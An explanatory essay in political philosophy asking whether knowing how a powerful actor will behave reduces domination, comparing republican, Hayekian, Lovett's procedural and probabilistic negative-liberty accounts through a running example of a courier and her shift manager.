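# Predictability and Domination: Does Knowing How a Powerful Actor Will Behave Reduce Its Arbitrary Power?

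## What domination, arbitrary power and predictability mean

In political philosophy, a person is dominated when someone else has arbitrary power to interfere in their affairs, whether or not that power is ever used. The standard examples are a slave under a master, a subject under a tyrant, and a wife in a society that gives husbands authority over their wives. Much of the recent writing on domination comes from philosophers in the republican tradition, which treats domination as the opposite of freedom. That tradition runs from the Roman republic to the English, American and French revolutions.

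People who live under such power learn to anticipate how it will be used. A servant learns which requests will annoy the master, and a shift worker learns which refusals the manager will remember. Philosophers disagree about whether this knowledge makes a person less dominated or only safer. It may even make her easier to control, since a punishment she can foresee can influence what she does.

### The master who never interferes

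Isaiah Berlin gave the standard modern account of "negative" liberty, or freedom as non-interference, on which people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Republicans test this account against the case of a benevolent master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a master whom the law allows to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, even to whip them for no reason, but who means well and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, his slaves have a good measure of it, and more than the slaves of an abusive master. They are plainly better off than those slaves, but many people are reluctant to call them freer.

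The example's second stage bears directly on prediction. One slave studies his master. Over the years he learns the man's psychology, stays on his good side and suffers less and less interference. On the non-interference view, his freedom grows with his insight, although the law has not changed and the master has given up none of his power. Republicans answer that the insight improves the slave's life but does not make him freer, whereas a reform that cut the master's authority would. They often quote Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

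Their own conception is freedom as non-domination. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop it, explains the difference by extending an image from Berlin. For Berlin, a choice is free when all its doors are open, including those the chooser doesn't want to go through. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of the doors at his own discretion. Even if he never shuts one, the chooser depends on his continuing goodwill. Pettit calls this standby control, meaning that the doorkeeper does nothing but the chooser gets through only because he allows it.

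Interference and domination can also move in opposite directions. Suppose an empire hardly ever meddles in a colony, and the colonists then win independence and set up a government that passes more laws than the empire did. Interference has increased, but most people would still say the colony had become freer, and republicans can explain why. Joseph Priestley made the point about the lightly governed American colonies when he argued that a parliament able to compel them to pay one penny could also compel them to pay their last.

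The vocabulary of domination is Roman: a *dominus* was a master, and *dominatio* was his relation to his slave, even when he was kind. Seventeenth-century English writers used the Roman contrast between slave and free citizen to argue against absolute monarchy. In *Discourses Concerning Government*, Algernon Sidney, whom the crown executed for treason in 1683, granted that cruelty makes one servitude more miserable than another. But he wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world", as much as the man who serves the worst. A slave, he explains earlier in the *Discourses*, "enjoys all at the will of his Master", and a prince who grants his people something by grace may revoke it whenever he likes.

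These writers also objected to not knowing what a ruler's will would be, and they seldom separated this complaint from their objection to depending on that will. In the *Second Treatise of Government* John Locke describes the freedom of people under government as having "a standing rule to live by", and as not being subject to the "inconstant, uncertain, unknown, arbitrary will of another man". Three of his four adjectives concern what the subject can know or count on. Sidney too, in a passage that the Online Library of Liberty's *Portrait of Algernon Sidney* reprints, objects to resting a nation's safety on the "uncertain will or understanding of a prince", who may be a child, senile or badly advised. Under most kings, people faced both problems, but the slaves of a gentle master with settled habits know what to expect and still depend on his will.

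### Interference, domination and arbitrary power

Interference here means an intentional act that removes, penalises or misrepresents one of a person's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first two with a bicycle. Running it over removes the owner's option of riding it, while slashing a tyre leaves her a worse option, riding it after she has repaired the tyre. Misrepresentation misleads a person about her options, for instance through a lie.

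Pettit calls penalising an option "replacing" it because, on his account, an option with a penalty attached is a different option from the original. A boss who will dock the pay of anyone who goes home at five has therefore taken away the option of going home at five on full pay, even if everybody stays late and he never docks anyone's pay. Counting punishments will miss this kind of interference. A reward that a person can turn down is different, because it adds an option and leaves the old ones in place.

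Pettit holds that one agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that the first can interfere in it on a "relatively discretionary basis", which he glosses as "with little or no difficulty or danger". An employer who may by law fire people at will meets this description however indulgent he is. The degree of domination depends on whether the ability to interfere rests on a passing opportunity, like a mugger's, or on a lasting inequality of power, how heavy the available penalties are, and how many obstacles stand in the way. Pettit also lets the ability vary with how congenial the powerful person finds intrusion, which seems to give character some weight. Elsewhere he limits this concession to extreme cases, where an inner reluctance disables the person, as a deep-seated neurosis might, so ordinary good nature does not reduce domination.

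This strictness comes from what philosophers call the robustness requirement. To be free of domination, people need protection that would hold even if those with power over them came to want to interfere. People who escape interference only because the powerful have no interest in interfering are lucky rather than free of domination. A constraint is anything outside the powerful actor's own will that stops interference or makes the actor worse off for interfering. To judge whether a master's domination has lessened, a republican looks for constraints before considering the master's temperament.

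Everyone has some power to interfere with other people, though, and not all of it is domination. Republicans use "arbitrary" to distinguish the objectionable kind, but they cannot mean whimsical or random, as the word suggests in ordinary English. If arbitrary meant unpredictable, a slave would become less subject to arbitrary power as he learned to predict his master's behavior, which is the conclusion republicans set out to avoid. "Discretionary" is closer but too broad. Congress gives the Federal Reserve wide discretion over money, and few would say that this makes Americans less free, provided the bank has to answer to publicly known goals.

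This report considers three accounts of arbitrary power. The political theorist Frank Lovett holds that power is arbitrary when it is not bound by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows. He treats who wrote the rules and whom they favour as separate questions. Pettit holds that power is arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control it, directly or through institutions. He now prefers to call such power "uncontrolled". On the third account, power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people under it. Passages in Pettit's early work suggest this account, and Samuel Arnold and John Harris defend it as the best version of his view.

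The interests account has had the fewest defenders recently because it needs a way to settle what people's interests are. If their interests are whatever is truly good for them, the theory of freedom becomes a theory of the human good, and a wise despot would dominate nobody as long as some mechanism kept him to his subjects' true interests. If their interests are whatever they themselves would say they are, people need some way to make what they say count, and the account moves closer to the control account. The interests account does preserve an idea that the other two can leave out, that a check on power should benefit the people subject to that power.

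### Mara, Dan and five versions of one power

Mara is a courier, and Dan sets her shifts. He can cut them in any week he likes, and when he does, she loses most of that week's pay. Every week he asks her to work on Sunday. She could not easily find another job as good. If she could, Dan's power would matter much less, because she would depend on him less. This case has five versions.

1. Dan cuts Mara's shifts at random in 20% of weeks.
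2. Dan always cuts her shifts if she refuses a Sunday and never otherwise. Nothing binds him to this habit.
3. Dan's policy is the same as in version 2, but it is now a published rule and an independent referee enforces it.
4. The rule and the referee stay, and the couriers can also contest the rule and amend it.
5. Dan is kind. He never cuts Mara's shifts, though he could.

Version 5 is a modern case of the benevolent master, with less at stake because Mara is not a slave and Dan has power over little beyond her hours and pay.

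In every version but the first, Mara can go through the year without losing a shift if she chooses. Those four versions would be equally good, apart from the Sundays, if only that mattered, but they already differ on the interests account. Dan's kindness in version 5 serves Mara well, but nothing forces him to keep it up. The referee in version 3 does hold him to a rule, but under that rule she loses either her Sundays or her pay.

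### What "predictable" can mean

In everyday speech Dan is predictable in all five versions except perhaps the first. But that word covers different kinds of knowledge.

Mara might have an unconditional forecast, meaning that she knows how likely Dan is to interfere whatever she does. The chance each week is 20% in version 1 and zero in version 5. The version 1 forecast is useful because she can expect about ten bad weeks a year and save for them. But she can't know whether one of them will be the week the rent is due, and if each week is independent of the last, her chance of going any given four weeks without interference is only about 41%.

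A conditional forecast tells Mara how Dan will respond to each thing she might do. In version 1 it adds nothing, since he is as likely to cut her shifts after she works a Sunday as after she refuses one. In version 2 she can't predict the cuts without it, because their likelihood depends on how often she refuses. Suppose she refuses one Sunday in five. Over a year she then loses about ten weeks' shifts, the same as in version 1, and someone who saw only her pay slips could not tell the two arrangements apart. Mara can, because in version 2 she can avoid all the cuts by working every Sunday.

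| Version | Chance of a cut if she works the Sunday | Chance of a cut if she refuses | What holds Dan to this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | Nothing |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | His own habit |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | A published rule and a referee |
| 4 | 0% | 100%, until the couriers change the rule | The rule, the referee and the couriers |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | His own kindness |

The figures for versions 2 and 3 are identical, but in version 3 Mara knows a rule that binds Dan, which is different from having a forecast, however accurate. The difference matters when Dan wants to do something else, perhaps because he has quarrelled with Mara or a cousin needs the work. In version 2 he can change his mind and her forecast will be wrong, whereas in version 3 he has to get past the referee. If Dan pinned his version 2 habit to the noticeboard, Mara could be surer of what it is, but he would be as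 free to drop it as before.

Forecasts based on habit can still be reliable. Someone who has done the same thing for twenty years may be easier to predict than someone subject to a poorly enforced rule. Whether a forecast is accurate is separate from whether anything binds the person to act as predicted, so one can matter to a theory even if the other matters little.

Forecasting a power, avoiding it and controlling it are also three different things. In version 1, Mara can forecast Dan's cuts, at least as a rate, but can escape them only by leaving the job. In version 2, she can use the forecast to escape them by working her Sundays. Philosophers call this adaptation, which means changing one's wishes or conduct to fit what a powerful actor will allow. The slave who kept on his master's good side instead used ingratiation, winning the powerful person's favour so that he chooses not to interfere.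 Neither method changes the power itself, and Mara's adaptation also gets Dan's Sundays covered.

Control, as Pettit uses the word, is influence over a power that also gives it a direction the subject accepts. Mara has influence of a kind in version 2, since what she does on Sunday determines what Dan does with her shifts. But she had no part in setting those terms and would not have chosen them. Version 4 comes nearer to control because the couriers can remove the Sunday rule, although Mara has only one vote among many and may lose. Version 4 may also leave her with a worse forecast than version 3, because the couriers can amend the rule and she cannot be certain what it will be next year.

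The five versions vary how often Dan interferes, whether Mara can foresee it, whether she can escape it, what binds him, and who has a say in the terms. Real workplaces usually mix these factors. In which versions is Mara less dominated, and why?

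## The view that rules known in advance reduce domination

One answer is that Mara first becomes less dominated in version 3, where Dan's habit becomes a published rule and a referee holds him to it. On this known-rules view, a powerful actor dominates people less when effective rules bind its power and everyone concerned knows those rules. Philosophers defend this idea today, but it is much older. In 1610 the House of Commons told James I that his subjects' most precious freedom was to live under "the certain rule of the law" rather than under an uncertain or arbitrary government. *Tempering Arbitrary Power* (Tamanaha 2024) takes this passage from the legal philosopher Gerald Postema.

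The petitioners wanted a law to give them certainty. But Dan's habit in version 2 is already certain enough for Mara to plan around, so anyone who prefers version 3 has to explain what the rule adds.

### Why Hayek compares laws to natural obstacles

The economist Friedrich Hayek (2011) gives an influential modern explanation in *The Constitution of Liberty*, first published in 1960. He defines coercion as arranging another person's alternatives so that the least painful choice is the one the coercer wants. The victim still chooses, but to serve the coercer's purposes. The state can stop people from coercing each other only by threatening them, so even a free society needs threats. Hayek therefore looks for a kind of threat that does little harm.

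Hayek thinks people can be free under general laws. If they know beforehand that an act will bring a penalty, and they can avoid the act, they need never suffer the penalty. Most private law works this way, since it forbids certain acts or enforces obligations that people took on voluntarily, and seldom orders anyone to do a particular thing. If the law also applies equally to everyone in similar circumstances, and nobody aimed it at a particular person, Hayek thinks it is no different from a natural obstacle. A farmer who knows that the river floods every spring can plant on higher ground without feeling ordered about, and someone who knows the law can plan around it in the same way. When we obey general rules, Hayek concludes, we are "not subject to another man's will and are therefore free".

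Taxation and conscription are harder cases for Hayek, because they order people to do particular things and nobody can lawfully avoid them. He answers that they are at least predictable, and that the state enforces them regardless of how a person would otherwise spend his energies. In his view, this removes most of what is evil in coercion, because a man who knows what tax he will owe, or that he will spend a fixed period in the army, can still follow a plan of life of his own making. Hayek concedes that military service is severe coercion while it lasts, and that a lifelong conscript could never be called free. But he thinks a known and limited term restricts a man's ability to shape his own life less than the constant threat of arrest by an arbitrary power would.

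Hayek's treatment of jury service suggests that predictability is not the main reason known rules reduce domination. Citizens cannot know whether a court will call them, and they cannot avoid serving if it does. Hayek approves of choosing jurors by lot because chance, rather than an official, picks them. He compares the result to an act of God, which disrupts people's lives without subjecting them to anyone's will. Jurors are less able than conscripts to predict their service, yet Hayek thinks the lottery spares them the worst part, which is subjection to another person's will.

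Hayek values knowledge that lets people plan and penalties that don't depend on any particular person's will. General laws usually provide both, but his successors have tended to favour one or the other. Tamanaha quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who follows Hayek and holds that the rule of law exists "to eliminate uncertainty in the interests of freedom". Postema says that its purpose is to temper arbitrary power, not to serve freedom.

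In version 1 of Mara's case, Dan cuts her shifts at random, which resembles the jury lottery. But a court must follow the lottery's rules, whereas Dan can stop choosing at random whenever he wants to punish someone. In version 2, Mara knows very well how Dan will behave, yet he is plainly coercing her by Hayek's definition, since he has made working on Sunday her least painful choice. Hayek would normally expect competition to protect a worker from this, because she could go to another employer, but Mara can't easily do that.

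Version 3 shows a weakness in the comparison with nature. Someone at Mara's firm drew up the Sunday rule to get Sundays covered, whereas nobody made the river flood to change the farmer's behavior. The rule is general, public and the same for every courier, but it still arranges her options to suit someone else. Hayek may have seen this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* notes that by 1973 he was separating the rule of law from the rule of legislation and associating it with something more like the common law, which develops case by case and is harder for anyone to direct. Law of that sort resembles a natural obstacle more than a statute does, but the Sunday rule is like a statute.

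### A law that enslaves every man for two years

Ronald Hamowy, a student of Hayek's at Chicago, thought the theory allowed far too much. In his review *Hayek's Concept of Freedom* (Hamowy 1981, first published in 1961), he imagines a law that enslaves every male citizen for two years at some point between the ages of 18 and 36. The law singles nobody out, and each man can foresee it and plan around it, so it seems compatible with a free society by Hayek's tests. Hamowy adds that such a law already exists under the name of conscription, which Hayek had accepted. The same reasoning would let a state restrict trade, or almost any other basic freedom, as long as it exempted no one.

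Hayek (1981), in *Freedom and Coercion*, replied in the same journal a few months later that he had never claimed a free society contains no coercion, since preventing people from coercing others is itself coercion. The aim, he wrote, is to keep coercion to a minimum. Even conscription may be necessary to prevent worse coercion by an invader, and he thought the Swiss owed their long period of freedom to having accepted this.

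Hayek prefers general rules to asking in each case whether coercion is necessary to prevent something worse, because someone would have to decide what was necessary, and everyone else would then depend on that person's opinion. General rules take the decision away from the official. He concedes that they leave room for "highly oppressive rules on some dissenting group", especially in religion. He therefore also requires that the only justification for such rules be the general purpose of preventing worse coercion.

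Hayek had already set out this requirement in *The Constitution of Liberty*, before Hamowy objected. He wrote there that, taxation aside, the state should probably coerce people only to prevent more severe coercion, though he applied this test to the legal system as a whole and doubted that every single rule could pass it. A two-year slavery law would fail the test unless it prevented more severe coercion, and Mara's Sunday rule would fail because it prevents no coercion. But this means that Hayek would object to both because of their purpose, even though they are predictable.

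The reply also leaves a good deal of discretion, since someone still has to judge whether a proposed rule prevents more coercion than it inflicts. Hayek moves that judgement from the official who applies the rules to the legislature that makes them. This helps anyone whom an official might single out, but it helps much less if the legislature dislikes a whole group.

Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, openly accepted the point Hamowy had raised as an objection. He compared conformity to the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which serves bad ends as well as good ones. Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018) explains that his tests concerned the form of the laws, such as whether they were clear, open and stable, and whether courts were independent and officials followed the law. McIlwaine, in *Denying Human Rights, Upholding the Rule of Law*, quotes his remark that a legal system based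 on racial segregation and religious persecution might in principle pass these tests better than any enlightened Western democracy. Slavery could pass them too, since clear statutes could define who was a slave and honest judges could apply them. Raz later tied the rule of law more closely to its purpose, saying that its virtue lies in helping to secure a government that acts with the manifest intention of serving the people it governs.

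Raz's original view allows that a slave state can meet all his tests for the rule of law. Rules in such a state bind the judges and the police, but a clear statute can let masters do as they like on their own property, which leaves every slave under arbitrary power. Anyone who argues that known rules reduce domination therefore has to examine whether rules bind each particular power, including powers in private hands.

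### Lovett's definition

In *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012), Frank Lovett argues that republicans should understand arbitrariness procedurally, not substantively. The test in his 2010 book, *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, is whether a power is "reliably constrained" by effective rules, procedures or goals that are common knowledge to everyone concerned. Bad rules can meet this test as well as good ones.

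Domination also requires that the people have a social relationship and that the weaker one depends on it. Cotton illustrates both conditions in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*. In a social relationship, what it is best for one person to do depends on how the other acts or is likely to respond. A commuter who buys a newspaper at a busy station has no such relationship with the seller, because he pays the same price whether he is charming or rude. The weaker person depends on the relationship if she would lose a lot by leaving it. An independently wealthy employee has a social relationship with her employer but doesn't depend on it. Mara meets both conditions, so whether Dan dominates her depends on whether his power is arbitrary.

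This definition handles Hamowy's slavery law better than Hayek's theory did. The law fixes when a man's two-year enslavement begins and ends, but if he is really a slave during that time, his master can order him about at will. Lovett can say that the law sets the dates of the domination without reducing it while it lasts. On Lovett's account, a conscript in an army whose regulations tightly limit what officers may demand is less dominated than a slave, however much he resents being there.

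In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism, Lovett imagines a community that regulates its members' lives in minute detail, always in strict accordance with known and non-arbitrary rules. Its members would have extensive freedom from arbitrary power but hardly any choices. Lovett says most people would not want to live there, and he takes this to suggest that we place some independent value on being left alone. So the known-rules view holds only that rules which bind a power make it less dominating, and it need not hold that more rules are always better.

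Postema and Tamanaha disagree about whether the rule of law should apply to a man like Dan. Postema thinks it should, because he counts as governing power any power to order people around and impose sanctions on them, including dismissal and the withholding of opportunities. Tamanaha objects that the historical writers Postema cites were mostly worried about rulers, and that the ideal asks too much when it extends to private persons and the whole of social life. The historical point seems fair, but the dispute is partly about how to use the phrase "rule of law". Lovett could give up the phrase and still hold that a rule and a referee can protect a courier in the way that laws and courts protect a citizen.

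### Whether a known habit counts as a rule

On Lovett's account, Dan cannot make his power less arbitrary just by being consistent and letting everyone know it. The 2010 revision of Lovett's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls power arbitrary to the extent that it is "not externally constrained" by commonly known rules. The later version refers to power that rules "reliably" control, and adds that the constraints must be resilient, meaning that they would hold across a wide range of changes in circumstances. Lovett takes a firmer position in his 2010 book, where, according to the encyclopedia, he joins other republicans in denying that self-regulation by the powerful can even reduce domination.

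Common knowledge is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Dan's power in version 2 stays just as arbitrary even if he describes his habit on the noticeboard. Mara gains protection only in version 3, where the referee provides it.

How well the rule protects Mara depends on its details, however. If Dan can post a new rule whenever he likes, the referee will enforce whatever Dan currently wants, and the constraint is not resilient. If the rule covers shifts but not routes, he can't cut Mara's hours after a quarrel, but he can send her up the steepest hills in town. She would still have to keep him happy, even though she knew exactly what to expect about her shifts.

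Some habits are harder to classify because other people enforce them. Cotton reads Lovett as counting effective social norms along with legal ones. Suppose that managers in Mara's town never penalise a courier for refusing a Sunday when her child is ill, and that a manager who did so would lose the other managers' respect and find his own couriers less willing to help him. The custom is unwritten, but these consequences place an external constraint of a sort on Dan. Hayek says that people generally, but not universally, follow such conventions, and tend to break them only when it matters a good deal to them. A custom like this might protect Mara in ordinary weeks and fail in the week when Dan is angriest. The resilience requirement concerns whether her protection would hold in that week, so on Lovett's account the custom counts as a constraint, but a weaker one than the referee.

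### A ruling group that writes down its privileges

Lovett makes the rules as unattractive as possible in his best-known case. One group in a society has acquired most of the power and wields it over the other groups directly, without constraint and for its own benefit. The other groups are too weak to challenge it, so they ask only that it codify its rights and privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The ruling group eventually agrees because the rules will favour it anyway and it expects to lose very little.

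Lovett holds that the code leaves the subordinate groups less dominated, although they have no say over it and its contents are bad for them. Blunt (2015), who rejects the argument, describes the gain in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* as a secure status. People know what to expect, and what happens to them no longer depends on the will of whichever powerful person they meet. Before the code, a lord could seize a man's field because he disliked him. Now the lord has to convince a judge that his privileges cover the field, and if they don't, the man keeps it.

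This should also give people less reason to flatter the powerful, because a lord who can neither exceed his privileges nor grant exemptions has little to offer in return. Cotton quotes the political theorist Michael Walzer, who says a society free from domination would have "no more bowing and scraping, fawning and toadying". The code could partly achieve this even where people remain thoroughly unequal.

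Children are a more appealing example of the same point. Parents have great power over their children, who cannot control it. In the 2010 version of his entry, Lovett argues that children benefited when Western law gave them rights because those rights made their parents' power less arbitrary. The children had not drafted those laws or voted for them. If people can become less dominated only by gaining control of the power over them, as Pettit's rival account implies, it is hard to explain why a law against beating children makes a child less dominated on the day it takes effect.

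In 2010 Lovett allowed that Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, and apartheid in South Africa might no longer be systems of domination in a possible world where they managed "strict adherence to explicit rules and procedures". Many readers find this implication of his argument hard to accept. The real regimes left police officers, registrars and employers with wide discretion over black people's lives. Without any of that discretion, Lovett thinks, the regimes would still be oppressive and deeply unfair, but something other than domination would have to explain why.

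Blunt reports two reasons Lovett gives for accepting this. The first is that domination should not be the only concept we use to criticise societies. If every political wrong counts as domination, calling something domination tells us very little about it. The second concerns democracy, which Lovett believes may well be the best means of reducing domination. He wants the claim that democracy reduces domination to be a finding, but it would be true by definition if "dominated" simply meant "lacking democratic control".

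Both reasons are sensible, but they don't settle the case of apartheid. A person could agree that domination is one wrong among many and still think that being ruled by a code one can never challenge is domination. And having no say could be only one source of domination, which would leave plenty to discover about what democracy does.

### Rules that are themselves the problem

In *What is arbitrary power?*, Samuel Arnold and John Harris (2017) object to Lovett's account using the rule "expel minority students". An official who must follow this rule has no discretion, so on Lovett's account the power he uses against those students is not arbitrary. Arnold and Harris expect Lovett to reply that a rule can be non-dominating and still be unfair. They answer that most republicans treat non-domination as the core of justice, so saying that a rule eliminates domination gives it high praise, which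 this rule does not deserve.

Their answer is more awkward for Lovett than for most republicans, because his 2010 book defines justice as minimising domination. That definition makes it hard for him to call a perfectly administered apartheid unjust. He can call it unfair or cruel, but he has to treat those complaints as separate from justice, whereas most people would see them first as complaints about justice.

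Cotton finds the same gap in the workplace. He says we want the law to limit and direct an employer's power, but many different laws would do that, and we need other values to choose one that does justice to the workers. A rule that forbade Dan to cut anyone's shifts for refusing to work a Sunday would constrain him just as much as the rule in version 3. Mara would much prefer it, but by Lovett's 2010 definition she could not say it would leave her less dominated.

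Arnold and Harris would judge the two rules by whether they force Dan to track the couriers' interests. A standard objection to such accounts is that people disagree about the common good, so some of them will experience any power exercised in its name as another person's will. Even if a firm sincerely believed that reliable Sunday deliveries were good for every courier, Mara would feel just as pushed around.

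Blunt's own objection is that Lovett overlooks the arbitrary power people can use in making the rules. Suppose a state has an official religion and bars members of other sects from its best universities. The law is public and the courts enforce it impartially. An admissions officer has to turn away a dissenter whatever her own prejudices, so Blunt agrees that she holds no arbitrary power over the applicant. But the lawmakers used arbitrary power to make the law, and the applicant can neither contest nor change it. Blunt calls this systemic domination, as opposed to the interactional domination of a slave by his master.

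Blunt illustrates it with a robbery. A gunman stops a passer-by and announces a rule, "your money or your life". An accomplice with a rubber cosh will beat the gunman if he shoots anyone who has paid. The rule is public, the enforcer is independent, and the victim can be reasonably sure that he will live if he hands over his wallet. Blunt finds it strange to say that the accomplice has ended the domination, since he is an accessory to the terms he enforces. Version 3 has an uncomfortably similar structure. The referee guarantees that Mara will keep her shifts if she works her Sundays, but she, like the robbery victim, never agreed to the bargain.

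Lovett argues against the idea that systems dominate by imagining an island where slavery is legal. One night all the slave-owners realise that slavery is wrong, and they leave and never come back. The slavery law stays on the books, but it makes little sense to call the former slaves dominated, because domination needs someone who dominates and nobody is left to exercise power under the law. Blunt can mostly accept this, because in his apartheid case the people who shape the laws fill that role. His only suggestion that a system might dominate with nobody behind it is a tentative aside about unalterable machines that enforce a dead legislator's code.

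Blunt's and Lovett's accounts are closer than this exchange suggests. Lovett's test applies to any power, including the power to make rules. If the ruling group can rewrite its code next year, no effective rule constrains that power, so it is arbitrary by his definition. The subordinate groups are no longer exposed to the whims of individual lords, but they are still exposed to those of the lords as a body. Blunt and Lovett disagree only about a code that the rulers can no longer change. Blunt would still call its subjects dominated because of how the code came about, while Lovett would not, because nobody now has arbitrary power over them. Such codes must be rare, since people strong enough to impose a code are usually strong enough to revise it.

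On the philosopher Christopher McCammon's view, dominating power is deliberatively isolated, meaning that its holder can impose his will on others while consulting nobody's judgement but his own. Even a bad rule can therefore reduce domination without ending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who may harass another person however he sees fit, until his society introduces a reliable rule that he may put his victim in the stocks but may not whip him. The victim had no part in making the rule and can still be put in the stocks. But the harasser no longer decides alone what happens, so his power is less isolated and he dominates less.

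A group can be isolated in the same way. Under Jim Crow and apartheid, white people had input into the laws and black people did not, so white people set the terms according to their own sense of how things should be. Making individuals less isolated may even make the group more isolated. Segregation laws also bound white shopkeepers who were willing to serve everyone at the same counter, and the more strictly the courts enforced those laws, the less these shopkeepers could act on that willingness.

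Mara could face this problem on a small scale. In version 2, Dan might make an exception if she tells him that her mother is ill. In version 3, the rule doesn't allow him to, and the referee will ask only whether she worked on Sunday. Her reasons can no longer affect Dan's decision, and nobody asked for them when the firm wrote the rule.

### Lovett's revision in 2022

In his later book, *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022), Lovett no longer requires that the dominating person be more powerful than the person he dominates. He dropped this condition after Andreas Schmidt described two gunslingers in a state of nature who are equally fast on the draw, each of whom could kill the other at any moment. Lovett also loosened his account of what rules must do to reduce domination. It might now be enough if "any sort of public constraint" limits how far people, or groups of them, can frustrate what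 others choose. The underlying question for him, much as for McCammon, is how far one person's practical situation depends on what another does or doesn't do.

This makes it easier to treat codification as a matter of degree. Lovett can say that a strictly rule-bound apartheid would dominate black people less than one run on its officials' whims, without having to say that it would not dominate them at all. Because the new wording mentions groups, he can also count the unchecked power of the people who write the code.

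It may also help with Arnold and Harris's rule. An order to expel minority students constrains the official by taking away his ability to let them stay, but it does not constrain his ability to frustrate their choices. If Lovett means his wording strictly, the order does nothing to reduce the students' domination. That is surely the right result, and Lovett can reach it without a theory of their interests.

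On this reading, only part of the Sunday rule in version 3 protects Mara. The rule forbids Dan to cut her shifts after she has worked her Sunday, which he could have done in version 2 if he had changed his mind after a quarrel or wanted to give her hours to his cousin. It also requires him to cut her shifts when she refuses to work Sunday, but this only takes away his ability to spare her. Mara is better protected than she was in version 2, as long as she keeps working Sundays. To take a Sunday off without losing the week's pay, she needs a different rule, and she has no way to get one in version 3.

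## The view that freedom depends on how likely interference is

In version 3 a referee holds Dan to his rule, and Lovett counts this as protection because the referee is independent of Dan's will. Other philosophers would say that the referee helps Mara only so far as he makes a cut less likely. On this likelihood view, a person is free to the extent that others are unlikely to stop her from doing things, so Mara would be just as free if Dan's kindness made a cut equally unlikely.

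Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have developed this view in the most detail. Both belong to the tradition of negative liberty. Republicans object that this tradition is concerned only with interference that actually happens. Carter and Kramer reply that a good measure of negative liberty already accounts for threats, powerful people's moods, and what would have happened if someone had disobeyed.

### How Carter and Kramer measure freedom

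Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, starts with the freedom to perform a single action. A person is free to do something if she is able to do it. She is unfree to do it if she would be able to do it were it not for other people's actions or dispositions to act. Kramer doesn't require that they intend to prevent her, so a careless mistake in Dan's schedule could reduce Mara's freedom, just as a deliberate cut could. If the only obstacle is natural, the person is neither free nor unfree. Kramer is neither free nor unfree to run a mile in under three minutes, for example, because other people aren't the reason he can't.

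He needs this third category because he wants to measure a person's overall freedom as a fraction. Roughly, the fraction compares what she is free to do with the total of what she is free to do and what other people prevent her from doing. People are naturally unable to do infinitely many things, such as flying around the galaxy once, twice, or three times, so counting these inabilities would put infinite quantities in the fraction.

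By these definitions, Dan's threat in version 2 doesn't make Mara unfree to refuse a Sunday or to earn a full week's pay, but she can't do both in the same week. Kramer therefore counts combinations of options that a person can exercise together or one after another. A dominated person loses many of these combinations, because each act of disobedience rules out whatever the punishment would prevent. Pettit reaches a similar result by arguing that a penalty replaces the original option with a worse one.

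Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain the idea with an image from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person's choices are like railway junctions. Some lead onto main lines with many further branches, and others lead into sidings. To know how free a traveller is, we must consider the whole network ahead of her, including the lines she will never take.

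This helps Carter and Kramer answer one of Pettit's objections, that on their view a person could make herself freer by ingratiation. Kramer imagines a large bully called Barry who stops Ernest from eating an apple. In *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, Moen (2023) explains that Barry won't let Ernest eat the apple now, but will let him eat it later if Ernest flatters him in the meantime. Ernest was therefore free from the start to eat the apple later by flattering Barry. When he flatters Barry, he uses that freedom and doesn't gain a new one. He lacks the freedom to eat the apple without flattering Barry first, both before and after he does so.

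Nobody can be sure which actions other people will prevent, so Carter and Kramer ask how likely it is that someone would stop a person from performing each action if she tried. Because these forecasts are conditional on her trying, the combination of a free Sunday and a full week's pay contributes nothing to Mara's freedom in version 2, even if she works every Sunday and never loses a shift. Moen notes that a person either has or lacks any specific freedom. The probability concerns whether she will have it, and her overall freedom varies by degrees as those probabilities change.

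On the likelihood view, Mara's freedom depends on the probability of interference, whether or not she knows it. Kramer criticises the historian Quentin Skinner, Pettit's best-known republican ally, for seeming to say that people are unfree only if they know that someone has prevented them from acting. Suppose Mara has just started the job under version 2 and thinks that Dan cuts shifts at random. She refuses a Sunday now and then and loses the week's pay each time. After six months she sees the pattern, works every Sunday and loses no more pay. On the likelihood view, her discovery helped her choose but did not make her freer, because the chances attached to each choice had not changed. On Lovett's account, by contrast, common knowledge of the rules is part of what makes a power less arbitrary.

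### Actual, possible and probable interference

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson argue in their 2007 article "Freedom from Fear" that freedom should be understood as protection against probable interference, rather than actual or possible interference.

Freedom requires more than the absence of actual interference, because a person can escape interference by luck. In version 1, Mara has about one chance in nine of going ten weeks without a cut. If that happened, she would have suffered no interference, but nobody would think her safer than a colleague on the same terms who lost two weeks' pay.

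Freedom would be too demanding if it required protection against all possible interference. *Being Free, Feeling Free* lists some of the threats mentioned in this debate, including rogue police officers, opportunistic muggers and enraged spouses. Such people could interfere with anyone, even in a well-run society. If the mere possibility of interference made us unfree, we would all always be unfree.

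Carter and Shnayderman make this argument most forcefully against a proposal by the political theorists Christian List and Laura Valentini. List and Valentini define freedom as the robust absence of constraints, whether or not the constraints are arbitrary, and they use the slave of a non-interfering master to argue that probability is irrelevant. Carter and Shnayderman repeat one of their passages about the slave with the characters changed. The slave becomes a man called Mark who wants to take a nap, and the master becomes his wife, who could easily stab him with a kitchen knife once he is asleep. She almost certainly won't, just as the master almost certainly won't interfere. In both cases only another person's decision prevents the interference, so if the slave is unfree to take a nap, Mark is too.

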